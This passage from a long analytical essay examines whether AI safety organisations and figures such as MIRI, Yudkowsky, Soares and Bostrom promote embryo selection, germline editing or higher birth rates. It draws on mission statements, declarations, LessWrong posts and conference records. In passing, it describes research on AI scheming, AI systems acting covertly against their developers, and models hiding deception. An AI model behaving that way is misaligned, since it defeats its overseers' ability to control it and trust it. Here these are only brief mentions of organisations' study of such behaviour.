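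The public polls also measure attitudes rather than advocacy. In the Harvard Medical School survey, 82 percent of respondents said they would be at least slightly interested in polygenic screening if they were already going through IVF, and 30 percent would consider IVF in order to get the screening. Few of these people are likely to have lobbied a legislator, funded a laboratory or started a company on the subject. The 2016 LessWrong survey did not ask about any such activity, so the 1,219 respondents who viewed genetic improvement favourably may have included dozens of advocates or almost none.

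## What AI safety organisations say about enhancement and birth rates

None of the 15 AI safety organisations in the table below promotes embryo selection, germline editing or higher birth rates in its mission statement or policy demands. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building AI smarter than people, comes closest to taking a position, and it leans against altering humans.

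Official positions are a better guide to commitment than opinion surveys, because an organisation that adopts a policy has to spend staff time and risk its reputation defending it. But organisations may keep quiet for reasons unrelated to what their staff believe, so silence is better evidence that an organisation has not committed to a view than that its staff reject it.

### Fifteen organisations

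Five of the organisations do research. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. According to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, some of the most dangerous risks come from "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Redwood Research looks for ways to manage AI systems that may deliberately act against their developers. The Center for AI Safety does research, trains new researchers and advocates safety standards. The Stanford Center for AI Safety is a university group whose methods include mathematical modelling of how a system will behave.

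Nine others are campaign, legal and policy groups that endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the Future of Life Institute published in March 2026. They are the endorsers that work mainly on severe risks from AI. The full list is long and also includes trade unions, churches and a travel website. The Future of Life Institute is the fifteenth organisation.

The evidence for the research organisations is their description of their own aims, while the evidence for the nine endorsers is a set of demands they all agreed to. Those demands are a fair sign of the endorsers' priorities but not a full account of any one group's programme. "None found" means the text in the third column contains no position for or against.

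| Organisation | Type | Text | Enhancement | Birth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Research | Mission and research focus | None found | None found |
| Apollo Research | Research | Mission, history and policy work | None found | None found |
| Redwood Research | Research | Mission | None found | None found |
| Center for AI Safety | Research and advocacy | Mission | None found | None found |
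| Stanford Center for AI Safety | University research | Mission and vision | None found | None found |
| Future of Life Institute | Campaign | Declaration, superintelligence statement, director's essay | Critical remarks, no policy | None found |
| ControlAI | Campaign | Declaration | None found | None found |
| PauseAI | Campaign | Declaration | None found | None found |
| Encode | Campaign | Declaration | None found | None found |
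| Alliance for Secure AI | Campaign | Declaration | None found | None found |
| Evitable | Campaign | Declaration | None found | None found |
| Torchbearer Community | Campaign | Declaration | None found | None found |
| CivAI | Public education | Declaration | None found | None found |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Legal | Declaration | None found | None found |
| CeSIA (French Center for AI Safety) | Research and policy | Declaration | None found | None found |

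*Date of check: December 2026.*

The research groups' current projects are unrelated to human genetics. METR's featured work includes an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic in October 2026 and an investigation of how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident. Apollo Research sells a tool for monitoring AI agents that write code, and its latest policy paper, from November 2026, is about what policymakers need to see inside AI companies. When its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified to the US Senate, he proposed four steps to take before AI models learn to hide deception. None of them involved making children smarter, which suggests that Apollo does not see this as part of the answer.

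The declaration has more to do with family life. Its 33 principles include one against letting AI supplant family, friendship and faith communities, and another against AI companies stunting children's mental or social growth. Both are about protecting families from AI products, and neither includes a recommendation on how many children people should have or how parents should choose them.

This way of picking organisations is biased, because a group that wanted to enhance people might have hesitated to sign a document with "pro-human" in its title. A search of the nine endorsers was therefore likely to find nothing. The bias doesn't affect the five research groups, none of which is listed as an endorser, although three employees of the Center for AI Safety signed as individuals.

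The sample of 15 organisations is also small. If a share *p* of all AI safety organisations promoted enhancement, a random sample of 15 would include no promoters with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁵, which is below 5 percent only when *p* is above 18 percent. Counting only the six organisations with texts of their own in the table, the threshold rises to 39 percent. The sample isn't random, so these figures are only a rough guide. Finding no promoters makes it unlikely that most safety organisations promote enhancement, but a minority may.

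The table also omits government bodies, safety teams inside AI companies, and policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), a list of grants to existential-risk and related projects, includes both institutes alongside METR, Encode and CivAI, so they belong to the same field. In the 2025 estimate of the field's size, ten of the organisations in the table had about 140 people between them, while the UK's AI Security Institute alone had about 75. That institute is unlikely to have a policy on embryos, because another British regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, decides which embryo tests clinics may offer.

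The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is not in the table because it is the most likely exception, and one line could not adequately summarise the evidence about it.

### "Keep the Future Human"

The strongest evidence of hostility to enhancement comes from the Future of Life Institute, which uses the word "human" in its campaigns. In March 2025 its co-founder and executive director, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, published a long essay that is mostly about something else, although its title sounds like a rejection of any attempt to redesign people.

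Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the worst dangers come from AI systems that combine three properties: high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above the best human level. Companies should build systems with one or two of these properties, which Aguirre calls "Tool AI", and governments should stop them from building systems with all three. He proposes four measures:

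- Developers would have to report how much computation they use to train and run large models.
- Governments would cap the total computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ operations, and the rate of computation at 10²⁰ operations per second.
- Companies that built highly autonomous, general and capable systems would be liable for the harm they caused, even if nobody could prove negligence.
- Regulators would license AI systems in tiers, with the strictest safety requirements for the most capable.

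None of these measures would affect a fertility clinic or a gene-editing company. The institute's campaign website, also called *Keep the Future Human*, has the same target. Its message is "We must not build AI to replace humans."

Genetics comes up in the essay's summary, where Aguirre lists technologies that governments have already limited, to show that they could limit AI too. The list includes nuclear technologies, weapons of mass destruction and space weapons, and ends with "the bioengineering of humans, and eugenics". In a footnote, Aguirre adds that armies have not created cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although this is probably possible, and that they held back by choice, not because anyone stopped them.

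Both passages imply disapproval, because Aguirre would not list a technology with weapons of mass destruction if he were recommending it, and he evidently expects readers to agree that these limits were wise. But he doesn't argue for the limits or propose new ones, and it is unclear how much they cover. The list is accurate for germline editing, which developed countries ban or tightly restrict, but not for embryo selection, since American companies openly sell rankings of embryos by predicted IQ. If "eugenics" means coercion by the state, a reader who thinks parents should be free to buy such a ranking could accept the whole list. The essay is therefore mild evidence that Aguirre opposes germline editing and almost no evidence of his view on embryo selection.

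Aguirre also has a different answer to the problem that led Tsvi Benson-Tilsen from AI safety to enhancement. He thinks society can do without "a million digital geniuses" because AI tools could help bring out the genius of millions of people already alive. He wants to give the existing population better tools and more time. A supporter of enhancement could reply that the two approaches are compatible, and Aguirre's argument doesn't rule that out.

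Even Aguirre's opposition to replacing people is conditional. He allows that humanity might one day decide that "running the world is better left to the machines", provided that it first understands the science and holds a worldwide discussion. Since he would leave that choice to later generations, he has not obviously ruled out letting them alter their own biology.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

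The Future of Life Institute went a little further a year later in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The preamble criticises a "race to replace" people with machines and complains that "An influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself." Replacing humanity means handing the world over to AI, while altering humanity could well include editing embryos to make them more intelligent.

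The complaint probably refers mainly to joining people with machines, because the document links to "The Merge", a 2017 essay by Sam Altman of OpenAI about humans and AI growing together. The essay also predicts genetic enhancement, along with superhuman AI and brain implants, so a broader reading is possible. But the institute did not turn the complaint into a demand. The nearest principles are that AI should not "enfeeble" its users and that AI systems should not become legal persons, and both concern machines.

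Only the Future of Life Institute signed the preamble. The other signatories agreed only with "the spirit" of the principles that follow, so the preamble's sentence about enhancement is not evidence that PauseAI or Encode oppose it.

The principles may avoid the subject because the declaration's endorsers were unlikely to agree on a principle about embryos. One endorser, Ryan T. Anderson, is president of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, which published Brown's case for restricting embryo tests. Others include Michael Baggot, a priest who teaches bioethics at a pontifical university in Rome, and London Futurists, a discussion group whose chair, David Wood, has defended transhumanism against Gebru and Torres. They did agree that children need protection from manipulative chatbots.

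One endorser, a conservative think tank called the Institute for Family Studies, does campaign on birth rates through its Pronatalism Initiative. It is an ally of the AI safety groups on AI policy. Its signature does not show that ControlAI wants a higher birth rate, just as the teachers' union's signature does not show that ControlAI wants higher pay for teachers.

### The statement on superintelligence

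The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* reached a larger audience. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe. The institute launched the statement on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

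Religious and conservative figures signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Moore called creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral", and Kim warned against racing to build them without "morally informed parameters". Neither man mentioned genes or births.

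Some of these signatories may well object to embryo selection on religious grounds, but the statement is not evidence that they do. Supporters of embryo selection also have a reason to sign it if they hope that a more intelligent generation will make AI safe, because they need AI development to stop for several decades until that generation has grown up.

### The argument from silence

An organisation's silence counts against a claim only if the organisation would probably have spoken had the claim been true. In terms of probability, silence multiplies the odds of a claim by

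P(silence if the claim is true) / P(silence if the claim is false).

If nine in ten organisations that promote enhancement would mention it in their mission or policy demands, and organisations that don't promote it never would, then finding no mention of it cuts the odds that an organisation promotes enhancement to a tenth of what they were. Nine in ten is a reasonable assumption, because it is hard to change laws or attract donors without telling anyone what you want.

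An organisation's silence on embryo selection is weak evidence about whether its staff privately approve of it. Suppose an organisation where most staff approve has a 2 percent chance of publishing a position on it, and one where few approve has a 1 percent chance. Silence would then multiply the odds that an organisation is of the first kind rather than the second by 0.98/0.99, which is almost exactly one. A researcher at METR who thinks parents should be free to rank their embryos by IQ has no reason to put this on METR's website, because it is unrelated to METR's work.

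The simplest explanation for why most of the organisations say nothing about enhancement or birth rates is that these topics are irrelevant to their work. The research groups study AI systems that already exist or that companies may build soon, and children born through an embryo-selection programme would grow up too late to help with those. Aguirre's essay cites forecasts of a 50 percent chance of AGI, by some definitions, within two to five years. A child from an embryo selected when the essay was published would be one to four years old by then.

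Disagreement among staff could also explain the silence. Rationalists seem to approve of enhancement more often than the general public does, so an organisation that recruits from both groups could expect an argument if it tried to agree on a policy, and would gain little from having a policy. There is no public evidence that such arguments have taken place at the organisations in the table.

The risk of losing support is a more plausible explanation for silence from the campaigns than from the laboratories. Ben Cumming, the Future of Life Institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing. The newspaper noted that these new allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. Such a coalition depends on its members leaving other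 subjects alone, and a safety group that endorsed choosing embryos by IQ would probably lose some of them.

The risk of alienating allies may explain why an organisation would not endorse enhancement, but it does not explain why it would not condemn it. Condemning enhancement would please many of the same allies and answer critics who accuse the field of eugenics. The Future of Life Institute has criticised "altering" humanity without any visible damage to its coalition. If the other groups were united against enhancement, some of them might have said so by now. Their silence is weak evidence that their staff are divided or think the matter is outside their remit, and it does not justify defenders of the field in calling these organisations opponents of enhancement.

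The programmes in the table are about AI, which is evidence against the claim that AI safety organisations generally promote enhancement as part of their work. Critics could reply that a movement may pursue enhancement without putting it in any organisation's mission statement, and the table can't rule this out. Employees can support enhancement in their own time, and a donor can fund AI research with one grant and reproductive technology with another.

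## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Berkeley Genomics Project

Critics' best evidence comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A former MIRI researcher now promotes germline engineering full-time, and the institute's two best-known thinkers have said publicly that making people smarter is the most promising path once AI companies have shut down. MIRI's official policy, however, is to halt AI development, and it leaves open what should come afterwards.

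### From alignment research to germline engineering

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the mathematician in both press accounts, spent seven years researching AI safety at MIRI. Mother Jones reports that he concluded neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to make AI safe. In his conference invitation, *Attend the 2025 Reproductive Frontiers Summit, June 10–12*, he says he worked on the problem for a decade in total and became "firmly pessimistic" in the final couple of years. In 2022 he began studying germline engineering, his term for embryo editing and other ways of shaping the genes a child is born with. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project with Rachel Reid to argue for the technology.

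Aligning AI may be too hard for people as they are now, but much more intelligent people might manage it. They would first have to be born and grow up, so the world would need to delay advanced AI by decades.

The Berkeley Genomics Project mostly writes, holds events and introduces people to one another. *Accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, its appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, sets out Benson-Tilsen's plans to make the public case for germline engineering, describe how scientists could develop it safely, and help funders, scientists and entrepreneurs coordinate. He has also written a book-length guide to the technical methods. He thinks that if investors and donors spent a billion dollars well, there would be about a 30 percent chance that within ten years any parents who wanted a "world-class genius" baby could have one.

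Benson-Tilsen wrote on Manifund that the project's ultimate goal was to reduce existential risk. A year later, in *Attend the 2026 Reproductive Frontiers Summit, June 16–18, Berkeley* (2026), he wrote that reproductive genetics "is not for" reducing existential risk, raising intelligence or anything else to do with AI. He argued that it exists for children and their parents, and that society has no right to use them as instruments. He still hopes it will help with AI, but asks people who share this motive to stay out of the field unless they put the freedom of future children first.

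This rule would protect families if people followed it, and it separates Benson-Tilsen from the eugenicists who wanted to breed a better population. It does not weaken the link to AI safety, because he says he took up the work out of fear of AI.

The Berkeley Genomics Project is very small. In early 2025 Benson-Tilsen was living on his savings and asking for up to two years' salary, and Rafe Kennedy donated $7,000. The project later reported that "very generous donors" had given enough to keep it running. In 2026 Benson-Tilsen was still the only person organising its summit full-time.

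### MIRI's official policy

Benson-Tilsen's views are not necessarily those of MIRI, his former employer. In MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, set out three objectives: to help bring about an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, to explain the danger to a broad audience, and to continue some research. Bourgon expected the first two to take priority.

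Bourgon mentions human enhancement only in the footnotes. One footnote describes a suggestion by Nate Soares, who led MIRI until 2023, that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and work instead on human cognitive enhancement or whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer). The argument is that regulators might struggle to tell when AI had become safe enough for development to continue, whereas these alternatives carry much lower risks and have clearer criteria for success. In another footnote, Bourgon writes that Soares and Yudkowsky both think humanity should leave alignment to "smarter (trans)humans". The footnote's example is uploading, another name for brain emulation, rather than embryo selection.

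Bourgon attributes these ideas to two named people and adds that staff differ in how much hope they place in alignment research. The update also says that MIRI avoids building particular beliefs into its identity so that it can drop any that turn out to be wrong. In 2024, MIRI therefore had no institutional position in favor of augmentation, its circle's term for raising human intelligence by any means.

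MIRI's later policy papers are also about controlling AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes its Technical Governance Team's research on four ways the world could respond to advanced AI. The team concluded that only one avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. In that scenario, governments build an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, and then probably use it to halt the most advanced work for a long time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for such a halt. Today's safe applications would stay available, and the halt would last until AI development can continue without the risk of catastrophe. The paper's abstract does not mention enhancement.

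Bourgon has also discussed germline engineering as a technology that people have held back. The notes for Bourgon's interview about AI on the podcast Clearer Thinking list germline engineering with nuclear and chemical weapons as cases that may show how far technological restraint can work. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute drew on the same precedent. An organisation campaigning for germline engineering would be unlikely to choose this example, although someone can cite the restrictions as proof that restraint is possible and still want to loosen them.

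### What Yudkowsky and Soares recommend

A commenter on *New report*, the LessWrong post announcing the treaty, complained that MIRI had no good exit plan for a long halt, but was sympathetic to a pause that lasted until people could augment or upload themselves.

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call augmenting human intelligence one of many things to try after a shutdown and "the one we currently think holds the most promise". They suggest that people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann might learn to notice their own errors well enough to know whether an alignment method would work before trying it. They doubt that today's researchers can do this, and compare them to alchemists, who could not tell a real insight from a mistaken one.

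Yudkowsky and Soares also say they would trust enhanced people more than AI, because such people would have essentially the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, while an AI's motives might be completely alien. They accept that a group of "genetically engineered supergeniuses" might try to seize power. They think society could manage this danger by enhancing people slowly, starting with people who are visibly altruistic, and giving them well-designed institutions to work in.

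They are less sure that augmentation is feasible. They have spoken to biotechnology researchers who see promising approaches, but they call it "very uncertain" whether the plan would work. They are more confident that it deserves much more investment, and they offer to introduce funders, researchers and policymakers who fill in a form to one another.

Yudkowsky and Soares are asking strangers for help, so this is more than a side remark. But they write that people who reject augmentation can still join them in shutting down AI development, and that humanity can argue later over whether to ban augmentation or subsidise it. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies also lists the page as only one of several answers in the online material for its chapter. Augmentation is best described as a long-term hope that MIRI's two leading thinkers promote in public but rank below a halt to AI development.

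MIRI's history suggests that its leaders came to rely on human enhancement only after their own alignment research had disappointed them. MIRI originally aimed to build superhuman AI as fast as possible, and turned to alignment around 2003. In December 2020 Soares wrote that its latest research programme had "largely failed". One commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* recalled arguing for enhancement in 2011 and finding MIRI too confident that it could solve alignment quickly by itself. Yudkowsky later wrote, in a message quoted in the same discussion, that even 30 to 50 years of hard work would not be enough and "You'd need intelligence augmentation first." Critics who trace AI safety to eugenics could point out that he was an Extropian in the 1990s, when that movement was enthusiastic about enhancing people. That past may have made the idea easier to accept.

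### Whether MIRI pays for augmentation

There is no sign that MIRI funds research on augmentation. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee said that donations had paid for alignment research, the governance team, and the book and its launch campaign, but did not mention any spending on biology. A small grant is possible, since MIRI does not publish a full list of its projects and the employee defended its freedom to try "weird things" without justifying each one.

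Supporters of augmentation have noticed the lack of funding. One commenter on the 2024 strategy asked why MIRI did not make "massive investments" in it. A reply called it "pretty unlikely" that MIRI should do such work itself rather than encourage others to. Another LessWrong reader pointed out that MIRI had about $19.8 million in assets at the end of 2023, enough to pay for a $4 million monkey experiment that a gene-editing advocate was trying to fund.

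MIRI's donors have probably paid for a little advocacy, since the book's website includes the recommendation and the invitation to funders. This advocacy is a tiny part of a campaign whose main message is that governments must stop AI companies.

### The Reproductive Frontiers Summit

The Berkeley Genomics Project's main event is an annual conference at Lighthaven, a converted hotel that Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) calls a home base of sorts for rationalists.

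| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 10–12 June | 16–18 June |
| Venue | Lighthaven, Berkeley | Lighthaven, Berkeley |
| Attendance | About 100 | One or two hundred expected |
| Speakers | Steve Hsu of Genomic Prediction, the Harvard geneticist George Church (by video), the law professor Henry Greely, the biologist Max Berry | Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, with others on embryo editing, artificial wombs and regulation |
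| Sponsors | None named in the announcement | Sponsorship on offer, none named in the announcement |

None of the named speakers is known for work on AI safety. Most are scientists or company founders, and not all of them were enthusiasts. Greely, for example, had called He Jiankui's experiment on embryos "criminally reckless" in a 2021 book. Berry was at the other extreme. According to Undark, Berry showed a slide stating that germline modification "is Only for Enhancement", on the grounds that parents can already avoid nearly all serious genetic diseases by screening embryos. Berry told the audience that 99 percent of the people in the room wanted to have a smarter baby "or things along those lines".

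Several participants told Undark that the blogger known as Cremieux Recueil, whom the magazine describes as a race science enthusiast, was there too. Benson-Tilsen would neither confirm nor deny it. When the 2026 summit was announced, someone asked whether racial theories would take over the event, since Hsu and Anomaly had apparently endorsed "human biodiversity", a term for claims about innate differences between races. Benson-Tilsen replied that the subject was off-topic and he would reject any talk on it. He said he would not screen everyone's private opinions, but would turn away a few specific people for reasons such as advocating racism.

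Critics can fairly cite the summit as evidence that enhancement advocates are welcome in rationalist circles, but it is much weaker evidence about AI safety researchers. Ticket sales helped pay for the venue, so hosting the event was at least partly a commercial service. The 2025 participants also agreed not to reveal one another's identities, so outsiders cannot count the safety researchers among them.

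### GeneSmith and Bootstrap Bio

Chase Denecke, who writes on LessWrong as GeneSmith, reached a larger audience than the summit did. Denecke trained as a software developer and worked on embryo selection at Genomic Prediction before co-founding Bootstrap Bio with Ben Korpan. In a 2023 essay, the two wrote that everyone's life depended on whether "a few hundred engineers and mathematicians" could learn to control AI, and asked whether gene editing could make adults more intelligent.

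The best-known of the essays is *How to Make Superbabies*, from February 2025, which proposes making many edits to stem cells and then growing the edited cells into an embryo. The Ukrainian-born biologist Sergiy Velychko had developed a method that greatly improved the survival of mice made from stem cells, and he needed $4 million for the next step, trying it on marmosets. Denecke had raised about $100,000 for the research and was also about to seek $8 million for Bootstrap Bio.

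AI appears near the end, as the reason for having a "backup plan". Denecke thought there was a more than 50 percent chance that AI would take over the world before the first superbabies grew up. But in perhaps 10 to 20 percent of possible futures, Denecke wrote, AGI would take a long time or a war or disaster would delay it, and gene editing would then become the most important technology in the world. Most of the essay is about biology, and it presents healthier children and even improved cattle as reasons to invest.

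Before Bootstrap Bio closed for lack of funding, its early backers included the pronatalists Malcolm and Simone Collins.

### What LessWrong's votes show

The essays were very popular on LessWrong. Most of the scores below come from GeneSmith's profile, and the score for an essay by the writer Sarah Constantin comes from LessWrong's *Human Genetics*. Two posts on other subjects are included for comparison.

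| Post | Year | Points |
|---|---|---|
| *How to Make Superbabies* | 2025 | 649 |
| *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* | 2023 | 475 |
| *How to have Polygenically Screened Children* | 2023 | 376 |
| *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* | 2024 | 325 |
| *Toni Kurz and the Insanity of Climbing Mountains*, also by GeneSmith | 2022 | 302 |
| *The Practical Guide to Superbabies* | 2026 | 217 |
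| *Superbabies: Putting The Pieces Together*, by Sarah Constantin | 2024 | 215 |

The top essay scored twice as many points as MIRI's account of its communications strategy, so the subject is clearly not marginal on the site. But points don't measure the number of supporters, because users can vote posts up or down and established users' votes carry more weight. If the average vote were worth two or three points, 649 points would represent roughly 220 to 320 more people voting up than down. Some of them will have wanted to reward a clear explanation of difficult science. Votes don't always show support for what an essay describes. Denecke's essay about a mountaineer's death on the Eiger, for example, earned 302 points.

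Voters are also anonymous, so the scores can't show how many of them work on AI safety. And because voting is free, a post can attract far more approval than commitment. *How to Make Superbabies* received 649 points, but too few of the readers who upvoted it were willing to invest to save the company behind it. The legal barriers to embryo editing would have put off many investors anyway.

### The objections on LessWrong

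The essay, *How to Make Superbabies*, drew more than 350 comments, many of them critical. Some objected that a variant linked to intelligence by comparing many people's genomes may only be near the one that has the effect, in which case editing it would do nothing. Others doubted that the effects of hundreds of edits would simply add up. If a variant helps by moving some feature of the brain towards its best level, many such edits together could push it past that level.

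One critic recalculated the predicted gains. The essay's defenders had already conceded two errors in its assumptions, which together inflated the effect of editing by a factor of √(0.9/0.6)/0.824, or about 1.5. A defender replied that better genetic predictors already existed and would roughly cancel this out, but admitted that nobody could rigorously check them until they were published.

Some readers thought enhanced people could be dangerous in the same way as AI. One compared them to a second species that might treat ordinary people as people treat animals. Another asked whether parents could select for empathy as well as intelligence, and was told that the genetics of personality was much harder and that the team hoped to study it "at some point". A critic replied that this resembled the AI industry, where companies race to increase abilities and leave the problem of good motives until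 later. Benson-Tilsen answered that the risks looked manageable and the need was urgent.

Some readers also objected on moral and political grounds. One was surprised that nobody had yet demanded an end to the research, and argued that private laboratories funded by rich technology enthusiasts would develop the technology and that it would not benefit everyone. Another complained that people were deferring to Yudkowsky even though he had given little public reasoning for genetic enhancement and had few strategic successes to justify their trust.

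A defender of the project also called people with an IQ of 60 "defective" in the thread, while insisting that killing or forcibly sterilising them would be immoral. Remarks like this worry critics, but one comment cannot show how common such contempt is on LessWrong.

### Too slow, or a distraction

The objection that matters most to AI safety researchers is that AGI will probably arrive within a decade or two, while a child conceived at the end of 2026 will not turn 25 until 2052. In *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen calls this "a very common objection". A commenter on MIRI's strategy made the same point and concluded that the only way to make AI safe was to slow it down.

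Yudkowsky and Soares largely agree with these critics. They write that augmentation offers no protection if the dangerous breakthrough comes within the next few years, and that it cannot work alongside an AI race. They disagree with the critics about what to do after a halt.

Benson-Tilsen is less worried about the deadline because he expects AI to advance more slowly. He told Mother Jones that the odds of AGI turning on humanity by 2050 were around 20 percent. He also argues that speeding up a slow remedy helps even if disaster is likely to come first. If smarter people could end the danger in 40 years instead of 45, starting now would remove the risk from those last five years. This is correct, but the benefit can't exceed the chance that humanity survives the first 40 years and would otherwise meet disaster in the next five. Someone who expects AGI by 2035 will think that chance is very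 small.

Supporters' own numbers give a rough idea of the benefit. Denecke thinks there is a 10 to 20 percent chance of a future with enough time. Benson-Tilsen puts the chance of developing the technology within ten years, given a billion dollars, at about 30 percent. Kennedy, the donor, guesses that existential risk would fall by about half if the plan worked and there was enough time. Taking 15 percent for the first figure gives

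0.15 × 0.30 × 0.50 ≈ 0.02,

which would cut the total risk by about a fiftieth. These guesses come from three people with different assumptions, so the product is only an illustration. A supporter could call a fiftieth of the risk of extinction a bargain at a billion dollars, and a sceptic could answer that the same money would do more good in research that pays off before 2035.

Other researchers reject the premise that ordinary people can't solve alignment. One commenter thought they might solve it within ten years if more of them tried original approaches, and pointed out that physics had also seemed stuck until Einstein. Within MIRI, Lisa Thiergart wanted the institute to do more technical research in support of regulation, and considered safety standards a priority for the next year or two. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that many AI researchers are drawn to the idea of having AI systems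 do much of the alignment work. They consider this plan hopeless, but people who prefer it have little reason to wait for a new generation.

Kennedy donated but raised a further problem. Von Neumann was probably more intelligent than the founders of the AI risk field, yet he might well have chosen to build AI. A generation of geniuses could therefore speed up dangerous research as well as safety research, and Kennedy worried that being slightly more intelligent than von Neumann would not be enough for them to see the danger.

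Benson-Tilsen has a different impression of expert opinion, writing in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that almost everyone whose thinking on existential risk he somewhat trusts seems to favour human intelligence amplification. But people tend to trust those who agree with them, so this describes his circle rather than the field.

### How many people work on both

Four people have both worked publicly on AI safety and promoted or written at length about enhancement.

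| Person | AI safety | Enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Seven years of research at MIRI, now over | Runs the Berkeley Genomics Project full-time |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Founded MIRI and campaigns for a halt | Recommends augmentation and offers to introduce funders to researchers |
| Nate Soares | Led MIRI and campaigns for a halt | Recommends augmentation and offers to introduce funders to researchers |
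| Scott Alexander | Helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress | Has written about embryo selection on his blog |

Alexander is the weakest case because he writes about embryo selection for a general audience rather than working to promote it. His interests in embryo selection and AI safety also seem separate. In *AI 2027*, superhuman AI arrives within a few years, long before any child born from a selected embryo could help control it.

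The table omits Denecke and Korpan, who were biotechnology entrepreneurs worried about AI, because neither is known to have held a job in AI safety. Ten other named people commented on the Berkeley Genomics Project's Manifund page, nearly all supportively, and some may work in AI safety. The count also misses anyone who supports enhancement privately or attended the summit without saying so.

A headcount understates the influence of Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the most famous people in AI safety and reach far more readers than a typical researcher. The field also produces more than its share of advocates. If one in 1,100 American adults promoted germline engineering full-time, the country would have more than 200,000 full-time advocates. Even so, the four people in the table are equivalent to about 0.4 percent of a field of roughly 1,100, and the only one who works on enhancement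 full-time has left the field. Adding Denecke, Korpan and all ten Manifund commenters would bring the total to 16, or about 1.5 percent.

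## Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill on genetic enhancement and birth rates

Critics focus more on two Oxford philosophers than on headcounts, because in a headcount a junior researcher counts as much as the people who supplied the field's basic ideas. Nick Bostrom defined "existential risk", founded the university's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which made the danger from advanced AI widely known. William MacAskill co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism and argued for longtermism to a general audience in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Both discussed birth rates and genetic enhancement in works that shaped AI safety, but as minor topics.

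### The passage on "dysgenic" pressures

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He called sudden extinction a "bang" and used "crunch" for outcomes in which people survive but never develop into something greater. The passage that critics cite, headed "'Dysgenic' pressures", describes one possible cause of a crunch.

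The passage has four short paragraphs. In the first, Bostrom suggests that advanced society may need enough intellectually talented people, and that such people seem to have fewer children "in some places". Over a long period, humanity might evolve into a less brainy but more fertile species. The other three paragraphs give reasons not to expect this:

- IQ scores had risen dramatically over the past century, although it was unclear whether people had become better at anything important.
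- Genetic engineering would soon let parents give their children genes associated with intelligence, health and long life.
- Human evolution is so slow that other developments would make the question moot.

In a 2022 article on pronatalism, the news site Insider wrote that Bostrom "worried" that declining fertility among the talented could bring down advanced society. That sentence covers only the first of the four paragraphs in Bostrom's passage.

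Bostrom also thought crunches were much less likely than bangs, and he advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking. He left a gradual loss of human fertility off his list of bangs because it seemed too unlikely to cause a global disaster. He made six groups of recommendations, on topics such as international cooperation and dangerous technologies, and none of them concerned who should have children.

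Parts of the paper still support the critics. "Dysgenic" is a eugenicists' word, and Bostrom took the idea seriously enough to list it. He also presented genetic engineering as a reason for reassurance, which suggests that he welcomed it. Later in the paper he said that intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance could reduce many risks, and he saw a strong initial case for pursuing all three "as vigorously as possible". He did not specify whether the augmentation would come from genes, drugs or something else. The paper is good evidence that Bostrom favoured enhancement in 2002, but it gives little support to the claim that he feared the wrong people were having children.

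### The paper with Carl Shulman

Twelve years later, in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, published in Global Policy, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated how much embryo selection could raise intelligence, how soon, and with what effects on society. They concluded that selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the next 50 years. Much larger changes would become possible if scientists learned to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells.

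This paper has a direct link to AI safety because Shulman worked on it as a research fellow at MIRI. The link also predates the paper, since Shulman first described iterated embryo selection in its current form in 2009, according to the EA Forum topic page of that name. The technique would put embryos through many rounds of selection in a laboratory without waiting for any of them to grow up.

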